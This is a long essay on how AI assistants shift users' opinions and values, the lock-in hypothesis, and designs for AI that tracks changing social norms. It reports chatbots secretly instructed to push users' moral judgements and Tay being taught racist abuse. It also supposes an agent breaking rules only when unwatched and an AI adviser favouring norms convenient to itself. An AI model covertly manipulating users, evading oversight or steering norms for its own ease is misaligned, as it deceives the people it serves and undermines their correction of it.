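An assistant that changes its users' views also changes what later models learn from those users. Suppose the staff of a care home ask an AI assistant whether residents may use their phones at dinner. The assistant has learned from human writing that many people find this rude, and its answer reflects that. A few of the staff adopt this view, put it in the home's newsletter, repeat it in messages to families and give good ratings to answers that agree with it. The next model trains on the newsletter and the ratings, which give it more evidence for this view than the previous model had, so its answers are a little firmer.

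This loop differs from model collapse, a better-known problem in which models trained on other models' output lose the rarer parts of what people write. Filtering out machine-written text can reduce model collapse, but it doesn't help when a person writes down an opinion they got from a model. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) places the loop "one step upstream, in people", because models shape human behaviour before anyone records it as human data. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) gives a reason to expect the loop to narrow opinion. Next-word prediction favours common patterns, which people then absorb into their own speech and writing.

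### Do people adopt what a model tells them?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, with hidden instructions to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good. When later asked for their own opinion, 45% of this group said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. Most participants hadn't simply accepted the suggestions, since on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without help. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them, and 30% of those whose assistant disagreed, found its suggestions unbalanced.

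Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a larger study from March 2026, in which over 2,500 participants answered questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. People who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did little to reduce this effect.

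Conversation can move moral judgements too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight mildly immoral acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating, arguing for strictness if it was below 5 and for leniency if it was above 5. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven people rated the acts again about two weeks later:

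| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shifts were large in statistical terms, at about 1.6 standard deviations towards strictness and 0.8 towards leniency. After two weeks they were about 2.3 and 1.1, although the paper's abstract gives 2.07 for the largest effect. The later ratings didn't differ significantly from those straight after the chat, though Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the harmless one. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less.

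The evidence is stronger for the immediate effect than for the lasting one. Someone who gives an unusually low rating by chance will tend to give a higher one next time. Because the chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, ratings could have moved in the same direction without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings at 5. Neither the low nor the high ratings changed significantly during the session, so the chatbot seems to have caused the immediate shift. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly without persuasion, so some of the difference that remained after two weeks might have appeared without the chatbot.

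These experiments used AI that researchers had told to take a side. Ordinary assistants seem to have a weaker effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. The others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

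All three chatbots shifted people's reported priorities from social interests towards personal ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the list did on a six-point scale. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI in the same session. Rahman and colleagues also found no sign that participants' values or advice had become more alike.

A temporary shift in people's priorities can still affect what later models learn if people write something while it lasts. The participants' advice shared words and ideas with what their own chatbot had told them. If they had posted that advice online, a later model could have trained on it long after their priorities had returned to normal.

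### Counting the same opinion twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) fear that if AI keeps learning from norms it influences, the loop could lead to lock-in, a state in which a set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to revise. They attribute the harm to double counting.

Suppose a carer is 75% sure, from her own observations, that residents sleep better with the corridor light off (odds of three to one). She mentions this to an AI assistant, and a later version that has learned from her agrees. If she treats its agreement as independent evidence as strong as her own observations, her odds rise to nine to one (90%), and after another round to 27 to one (96%), though she has observed nothing new. The assistant's developers make a similar mistake if they treat her growing certainty as new evidence about the light.

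The formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all want to know the same number. At each step, each person makes a new observation with some random error. Confidence can be expressed as a number of observations, so someone with a confidence of 20 is as sure as 20 observations would justify. If the AI makes no observations of its own, the rules are:

person's confidence = own observations so far + λ₂ × AI's confidence

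AI's confidence = λ₁ × (N − 1) × average person's confidence

Each side uses the other's confidence from the previous step. λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means counting the other's evidence the same as one's own, and 0.1 means counting ten of the other's observations as one. A person's belief is the average of their own observations and the AI's belief, weighted by the amount of evidence behind each, after adjusting for trust.

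Confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If this factor is more than 1, confidence grows exponentially while real observations arrive at a steady rate, so each new observation counts for less. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of settling on the true number. If the factor is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach the true number.

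For 100 people and one AI, 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so lock-in needs only a trust of slightly more than 0.1 on both sides. The table compares two levels of trust after 20 steps:

| | Trust of 0.05 on both sides | Trust of 0.2 on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for each round trip | 0.25 | 4 |
| Observations each person has made | 20 | 20 |
| Observations the whole group has made | 2,000 | 2,000 |
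| Observations that each person's confidence implies | 26 | 932,000 |

In the right-hand column, observations from the first two steps carry three-quarters of the weight in everyone's belief, because they have been through the feedback loop most often. The group is about as accurate as it would be with 333 independent observations, and it will never improve.

The group's belief is as accurate as 333 observations would make it, so its typical error is about a twentieth of the error in a single observation. In the theorem, "false" means "not exactly true", so a group with good early evidence may lock in a false belief that is nearly right. The result is much more worrying if the early evidence misled everybody in the same direction, because no amount of later evidence would correct the error.

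It is also unclear whether real chatbots exceed the threshold, because the paper doesn't estimate how much any real system trusts its users or how much they trust it. A large user base doesn't guarantee lock-in. With a million people, trust of just over 0.001 on both sides would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI gives all its users together a fixed weight of 3, however many there are, and each of them trusts the AI at 0.2. The product is then 0.6 for 100 users or 100 million, which is below the threshold, so the group reaches the truth.

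People can give an AI's answer a lot of weight. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the algorithm disagreed and almost never when it agreed, and their own bias grew. But judging faces in a laboratory is very different from deciding what is right, and a rate of changed answers can't be converted directly into λ₂.

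### A simulation and a year of conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using a language model. They had OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and an authority that these people consulted. The authority formed its view only from theirs. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The simulated people began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them held the same fairly extreme view. Opinion also converged near one end of the scale on the other three topics.

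The instructions made this outcome likely. They required the agents to take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words without calling the issue complex, and required the authority to pick one of the existing opinions. No new evidence arrived. The simulation illustrates how lock-in could happen, but it is weak evidence that people would behave this way.

The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted about 5.4 million ideas from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on the same branch. They measured how far apart on the tree two randomly chosen ideas from users' messages tended to be, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The main analysis used the 2.5% of ideas that concerned morality, politics or religion.

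Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden ideas fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. If newer versions had learned from users influenced by older ones, diversity should start to fall faster at those dates. On the main measure it did so all three times, though other measures of diversity gave mixed results for one of the switches.

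The evidence was weaker when the researchers followed the same heavy users over time. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The six results are also far from independent, because they are based on much the same conversations.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having seen more recent human text, and any of these differences might change what people discuss with it. The measure also counts topics rather than opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate would score as similar because they mention many of the same ideas, and people who agree about everything could score as diverse if they discuss many subjects.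 The data therefore suggest that something narrowed the range of subjects at these dates, but they provide little evidence about whether users came to agree.

### What keeps opinions apart

The rise among GPT-3.5 users shows that AI can also widen what people think about. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more purposes. They also list factors that their theorem leaves out, including fact-checking and abilities that models acquire from sources other than people. A model that learns from measurements or computer-checked proofs adds evidence that hasn't already passed between people and models. AI can also correct shared errors as well as spread them, as when it talked people out of conspiracy theories in the studies mentioned earlier.

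*Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found that AI use makes people's creative work slightly more alike, especially when the task leaves little room for variation. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that individual work improved when people used one shared AI agent, but that the work as a whole became less varied as more of them used it. Using more varied agents helped preserve variety.

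The loop could even drive groups apart. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each model learns from its own users, the models may diverge and attract audiences that differ even more.

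To test the learning step, the researchers trained two copies of each model, one on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican one. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies answered 41% of the questions differently for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. On average, the differences followed party lines in every run.

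The full spiral remains a hypothesis, because an audience split of 90 to 10 is far more extreme than today's and nobody in the study chose between the retrained models. Törnberg and colleagues also suppressed the divergence in an even smaller model by having both copies learn from the general population instead of from separate audiences, which cut the share of different answers from 32% to 4%.

That result creates a dilemma, because pooling everyone's feedback puts all users into one loop, as in the lock-in theorem. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models a similar loop for writing style, also treats the choice between a shared and a personal model as important. With one person and one AI, the theorem's condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them must give more weight to the other's evidence than to its own. Lock-in is then harder to reach, although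 it might still happen between a flattering assistant and a devoted user. Separate loops preserve differences between people, but each person or group may hear less from the others.

### False beliefs and harmful values

Lock-in can involve facts or values. Qiu and colleagues give the belief that the sun goes round the earth as an example of factual lock-in, and support for slavery or racism as an example of value lock-in. Their theorem strictly covers only facts, because it assumes a true number that everybody can observe. Whether residents sleep better with the light off is a factual question. The home could record their sleep for a month, and someone who had never consulted the assistant could see from the records that the staff were wrong.

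An AI can make its own false claim about a norm come true, because whether something is rude depends partly on what people expect of each other. Suppose only 30% of the residents mind phones at dinner, but the assistant tells everyone that most people do. Residents who want to fit in will put their phones away, notice that others have done the same, and start to frown at anyone who doesn't. By Bicchieri's definition, the home now has a social norm. A survey would confirm what the assistant had told them, and the next model would learn it as a fact about the home. This does little harm if the rule is about phones, but it would matter much more if the assistant had exaggerated support for shunning somebody.

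Values that people hold regardless of what others do, such as opposition to slavery, can't be checked against a measured truth, but the arithmetic of double counting still applies to them. If people revise their values in the way the model describes, the group will settle close to the average of its early views, whether those were good or bad. A strong enough loop that began in 1996, when only a minority of Americans supported same-sex marriage, would have given little weight to everyone who changed their mind afterwards. The slow assistants in Google DeepMind's model delay such a change in values, whereas lock-in would stop it.

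The evidence that this could happen to values is weaker than for opinions on particular questions. People's underlying values usually change only over years, and the shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured disappeared within one task. But nobody in these experiments used an assistant daily for years, and a person who grows up with one may have fewer settled values to begin with.

Loss of diversity in people's values is a poor measure of harm. Nearly everyone now condemns slavery, and few would want more disagreement about it. A moral consensus is dangerous if people can no longer revise it when they have good reason to. One rough test is whether people can still explain the view and answer objections to it, or hold it only because every source they consult repeats it.

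People who hold a false belief about the world often suffer the consequences themselves, which gives them a chance to notice the mistake. The carers who are wrong about the corridor light, for example, will have to deal with tired residents. But people who hold a harmful value may not suffer from it at all, because the harm falls on others. If complaints from those who are harmed make up only a small part of what the next model learns from, its answers will give the majority little reason to reconsider.

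## Whether an AI should follow norms as they change

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in March 2016 because some Twitter users had deliberately taught it racist abuse. Tay did harm because it kept up with its users so well, although an AI that falls behind its users' norms can also do harm.

Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Suppose 10,000 people send a chatbot one message each, and 200 others send it 100 abusive messages each. The abusers are 2% of the users but write two-thirds of the messages. A small group would find it much harder to skew a system that gives each person equal weight, unless its members open more accounts.

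Counting people instead of messages doesn't help if most people change their views. A society can turn against a minority within a few years, and an assistant that tracked majority opinion would do the same. An assistant that learned slowly would keep the older, kinder norm for longer, but it would keep old wrongs for just as long, like the model trained on pre-1931 text that generated warnings against interracial marriage. Changing the learning speed doesn't solve this, because it speeds up or delays good and bad changes alike.

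### When a change is an improvement

Suppose ten norms change in a generation, seven for the better and three for the worse, and a slow AI system adopts every change ten years late. If all the changes matter equally, the delay loses 70 years of benefit and avoids 30 years of harm, so a faster system would do better. But if one of the bad changes does five times as much harm as each of the other two, the delay avoids the equivalent of 70 years of harm (10 + 10 + 50), and a faster system would do no better.

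People who want AI to follow norms quickly need to assume that most changes are improvements and that the bad ones are rarely disastrous, unless they argue that a community is entitled to change its own norms, even for the worse, and that machines shouldn't obstruct it. People who prefer a slow system need to assume that older norms are usually safer, perhaps because they have survived more criticism. Someone who denies that any norm is better than another can't object to cruelty or old wrongs in themselves. The only fault they can find in a system is a mismatch with the people around it, so for them faster learning is always better.

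Records of what people prefer don't show which changes are improvements. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift in taste in such a record. The paper draws on several philosophical accounts of what makes a new value or norm better. It may correct an error or omission in the old one, help a group reach better outcomes reliably, or resolve a conflict, as when respect for the other person explains when honesty should come before tact. The reasons for it should also be coherent and fit the facts.

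These signs are useful because people can look for them before the majority has changed its mind. They also help distinguish a change people would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation or outside pressure, although both would move an opinion poll by the same amount. But people will disagree about what counts as an error, so somebody still has to judge.

### A constitution that a company revises

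Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document describing how their models should behave, and use it to train them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says it aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Anthropic published the first version in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. One reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the replacement explains the reasons behind the company's intentions in much more detail.

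OpenAI revises its document, the Model Spec, more often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describe these revisions:

- September 2025: principles for agents that act on a user's behalf, such as staying within an agreed scope and preferring actions that someone can undo.
- October 2025: guidance on users with signs of delusion or mania, and on not encouraging people to rely on the assistant instead of other people.
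- December 2025: principles for users aged 13 to 17.
- August 2026: more on teenagers, and on handling false premises.
- October 2026: a reorganisation around five values, namely faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The gaps between revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranged from about six weeks to eight months, so a company can change a rule quickly once it decides to. But most of these changes responded to new products or to problems in how people used chatbots, rather than to a shift in public morals. The October revision also added a default to follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This lets a model respond to some changes in norms before the document is revised, but the model has to work out which norms are relevant.

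The company decides what the document contains. OpenAI used public input for the September 2025 revision but chose what to adopt. The public may also find such documents hard to judge. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that if Anthropic considers its constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version better suited to that audience. Anthropic says it wrote the text mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility.

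A written text also leaves a lot open to interpretation. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. If the company adds "but be safe" after another mishap, the model might start refusing all medical questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

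The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks the problem is having a constitution without courts. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that phrases such as "due process" have to be general to survive decades of change, so a society also needs a procedure for deciding what they mean. One of her examples is a model that has learned it is bad to draw only white men, and applies this when someone asks for German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would know that the rule doesn't fit this request, or would ask what the picture was for.

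### Adapting to users and communities

A second design lets the system keep learning after release, from conversations, ratings and the reactions of people around it. Current assistants do some of this. The October Model Spec includes guidance on using conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what a person wants. A more ambitious system would also track the norms of a workplace or a town.

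The best argument for this design is that some norms change too quickly for anyone to write them down. Hadfield gives the example of mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a model that relied on what it had already learned would soon have been wrong. She compares such a model to a system with its sensors switched off. Local learning also suits differences that don't need a general rule, such as how formally people in one office write to each other.

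Nobody in particular decides what such a system learns. The people who use it most or react most strongly have the most influence, as they did with Tay. People the system never serves leave no ratings, so they have no influence.

Users' behaviour is also unreliable evidence of their values, even in conversation. Edelman and colleagues point out that after a long exchange, it is hard to distinguish what a user wanted from what the user merely accepted at the model's suggestion. A system that treats acceptance as evidence of a value is partly learning from its own suggestions, which starts the feedback loop.

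### Institutions that AI systems could consult

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI and democracy, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose new bodies called Model Specification Institutions. These would do for AI agents roughly what courts and juries do for people:

1. A community brings together an assembly, expert panel or jury under selection rules that its own democratic procedures have set.
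2. Its members write and maintain a document on acceptable conduct.
3. The institution turns this into example cases and a reward model, which developers can use in training.
4. When an agent meets an unclear case, it asks the institution through an online service, which returns a judgment before the agent acts.

Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and an elected official messages it asking it to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. A retailers' association could set up an institution with a written rule that agents should resist political pressure, and the agent could apply that rule by itself. If the official instead accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent may need to ask whether a court has confirmed this and whether the accusation is a good enough reason to drop the supplier.

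Human juries couldn't answer every such question. If agents make a billion decisions a day and one in 10,000 is unclear, they will ask 100,000 questions a day. Answering them all would take 60,000 jurors, in juries of 12 that each settle 20 cases a day. The essay therefore allows for a system that predicts what a jury would decide, with real juries hearing some cases to keep the predictions accurate. The predictions would lag behind public opinion if too few new cases reached a jury.

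The essay also requires more than the ability to avoid punishment, because an agent could do that by breaking rules only where nobody notices. It measures compliance by how many more punishable actions the agent takes than a fully compliant one would, whether or not anyone punishes them. A care robot that walked in front of the television whenever the staff were out would score badly.

This design handles an agreed change in norms better than the others. Hadfield's theory of punishment requires a stable shared source of rules, but a legislature or court can change one rule without weakening people's confidence in the rest. The essay's examples are the requirements to wear seat belts and to serve customers of all races, neither of which used to exist.

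The design's weak point is that an institution can faithfully represent a community with cruel norms. Hadfield accepts that there are terrible values in the world, but replies, "That's the human problem." She thinks it would be undemocratic and unstable for researchers to choose good values and put them into machines. This is a strong argument against letting a few companies decide, but a less convincing reason to have machines support whatever a community decides, because the essay also proposes that agents help enforce the rules, for example by refusing to do business with people who break them. An unjust rule would then have many more tireless enforcers.

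### Learning the direction of moral change

*ProgressGym*, the framework that uses models trained on nine centuries of text, tests whether a system can keep up with each century's values, then adds two harder tests. Qiu and colleagues argue that a system that only follows people will tend to reinforce the status quo, so in the second test it must predict later values from earlier ones. In the third, the system's answers are also used to train the model that stands in for people, and the researchers check whether this moves that model's values towards or away from those of later centuries.

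An AI in a slave-owning society that could predict how norms would change might have recognised that slavery was likely to become unacceptable, without being told the correct moral theory. The researchers' simplest approach to prediction is to extrapolate from past trends.

The main difficulty is that the tests treat later values as better. For each century, the score in the prediction test adds up terms of this form:

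largest similarity between the AI's values and those of any century from m onwards

The score has one term for each starting century m, and each term covers a range of centuries that includes the 21st. An AI in the 13th century that already had 21st-century values would therefore get the maximum score. This means the test can reward an AI for anticipating today's morality, but not for improving on it.

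Trends can also reverse. In the texts that Qiu and colleagues collected, religious themes peaked in the 16th century and then fell sharply, so extrapolating from earlier centuries would have given the wrong answer. The same can happen over a few years. Extending the long rise in American support for same-sex marriage beyond 2022 would have given a forecast of about 78% for 2026, but support is still below its peak.

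The designers have a good deal of power because they choose the texts, the measures of value and the length of the trend. The choice of texts favours some people over others, because more than 90% of the documents are in English and, for most of the nine centuries they cover, few people could write or publish.

Another approach is to learn why people change their minds, instead of which way opinion is moving. Edelman and colleagues describe a method in which a language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A survey of preferences would divide people into opponents and supporters of abortion. In the interview, people describe what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, and they may mention kindness or support. This makes it easier to find values that people on both sides recognise,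 but it doesn't settle whether abortion is right.

### A restaurant that refuses customers by race

In 1940, many restaurants in the American South refused black customers or served them separately. Most white residents supported this, and segregation laws often backed it. Protests in the early 1960s made the practice a national dispute, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned it. Nearly everyone now regards the change as an improvement, which makes it a useful test. Suppose an AI agent had handled reservations for one of these restaurants throughout. The entries below are judgements about what it would probably have done:

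| Design | 1940 | Early 1960s | After the 1964 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company constitution | Depends on how the company treats local norms | Probably leaves the choice to the restaurant | Serves everyone once the company revises the text |
| Adaptation to users | Refuses black customers | Varies between restaurants | Serves everyone where customers accept it |
| Institutions | Refuses black customers | Depends on whether local or national bodies prevail | Serves everyone immediately |
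| Direction of change | Depends on which period it learned from | May favour serving everyone | Serves everyone |

A constitution like OpenAI's current Model Spec would have given the agent conflicting guidance in a segregated town in 1940. The Model Spec's value of care includes both attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. Attending to the circumstances of the family at the door would have favoured serving them, while following the town's norms would have favoured turning them away. The company might have been less prejudiced than the town, but it would also have risked losing white customers.

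An AI that adapts to changing norms might have defences against the kind of coordinated abuse that led Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive tweets in 2016. If those defences look only for coordination, they would also block reformers. In February 1960, four black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a lunch counter reserved for white customers and asked for service, and similar sit-ins soon spread to other cities. An AI with such defences might have classified the sit-ins as a small, organised group's attempt to change a norm, and ignored them.

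There are better ways to tell the two groups apart. The students gave reasons that anyone could consider, and they accepted the risk of arrest and assault. Tay's abusers risked almost nothing, and the harm fell on the people they insulted. A system should therefore consider the reasons for a proposed change and whom it would harm, as well as how many people support it.

A local institution in 1940 would have had little claim to be democratic, because southern states kept most black residents from voting and serving on juries. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell could reject it for this reason, since they define a democratic order as one that reflects the equal worth and dignity of all. This is a good answer, but it makes equal worth a condition that the community can't vote away. Their design then depends partly on a fixed value, although they want AI to adapt to a changing society instead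 of relying on fixed values.

An agent's prediction of how norms will change depends on the period it learned from. The United States moved towards equality when it abolished slavery in 1865, but southern states then spent decades taking rights away from Black Americans and passing segregation laws. An agent trained on those later decades could have predicted more segregation.

### Letting AI suggest changes and people make them

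A fifth proposal draws on contractualism, the philosophical view that principles are justified if nobody could reasonably reject them. An AI would work out the purpose of a norm, point out where norms conflict and suggest revisions, but people would decide whether to adopt the revisions. When the AI was unsure what a norm required, it would ask.

In 1940, the reservation agent could have told the owner that the restaurant claimed to welcome any well-behaved customer who could pay, and that black customers could reasonably reject a rule that excluded them. This might have helped an owner who already had doubts. But if the agent had to follow the existing rule until people changed it, it would have kept turning families away for another 24 years. It seems better to let an AI decline to carry out a seriously unjust rule, as a decent employee might, but not to let it impose a new rule on everybody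 else.

The proposal also needs a fair way to decide. Under simple majority rule, 60% of a community could approve a norm that exploits the other 40%. If everyone had to agree, the community would hardly ever change anything. Contractualists can appeal instead to what people would accept after a fair discussion, but they then have to say what makes a discussion fair and who may take part.

An AI adviser might also favour norms that are easy for it to follow. A delivery robot that has trouble moving through crowded pavements, for example, might suggest that pedestrians should always give way. One precaution is to have one system suggest changes to norms and a different system follow them. However, an adviser that talks to millions of people could still influence public opinion, which might later appear to confirm its advice.

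Hadfield treats following human institutions and taking part in them as separate questions. She puts following them first and leaves people to decide whether AI agents should help shape the rules. As a warning, she points to corporations, which American law treats as persons for some purposes. They gained rights of political speech, and she thinks their influence on politics may show that this was a mistake.

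An AI also doesn't need to learn every norm at the same speed. It can adopt a new greeting or queueing custom within a day, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. It should be much slower to accept that a group no longer deserves protection, and should look for agreement from the people who would lose that protection. This rule would have stopped Tay's abusers while leaving the AI free to learn from the students in Greensboro. It could still go wrong, because people often describe a restriction as a protection. Many laws once kept women out of certain jobs, supposedly for their own good, so the AI would have to ask the people a restriction is meant to protect.
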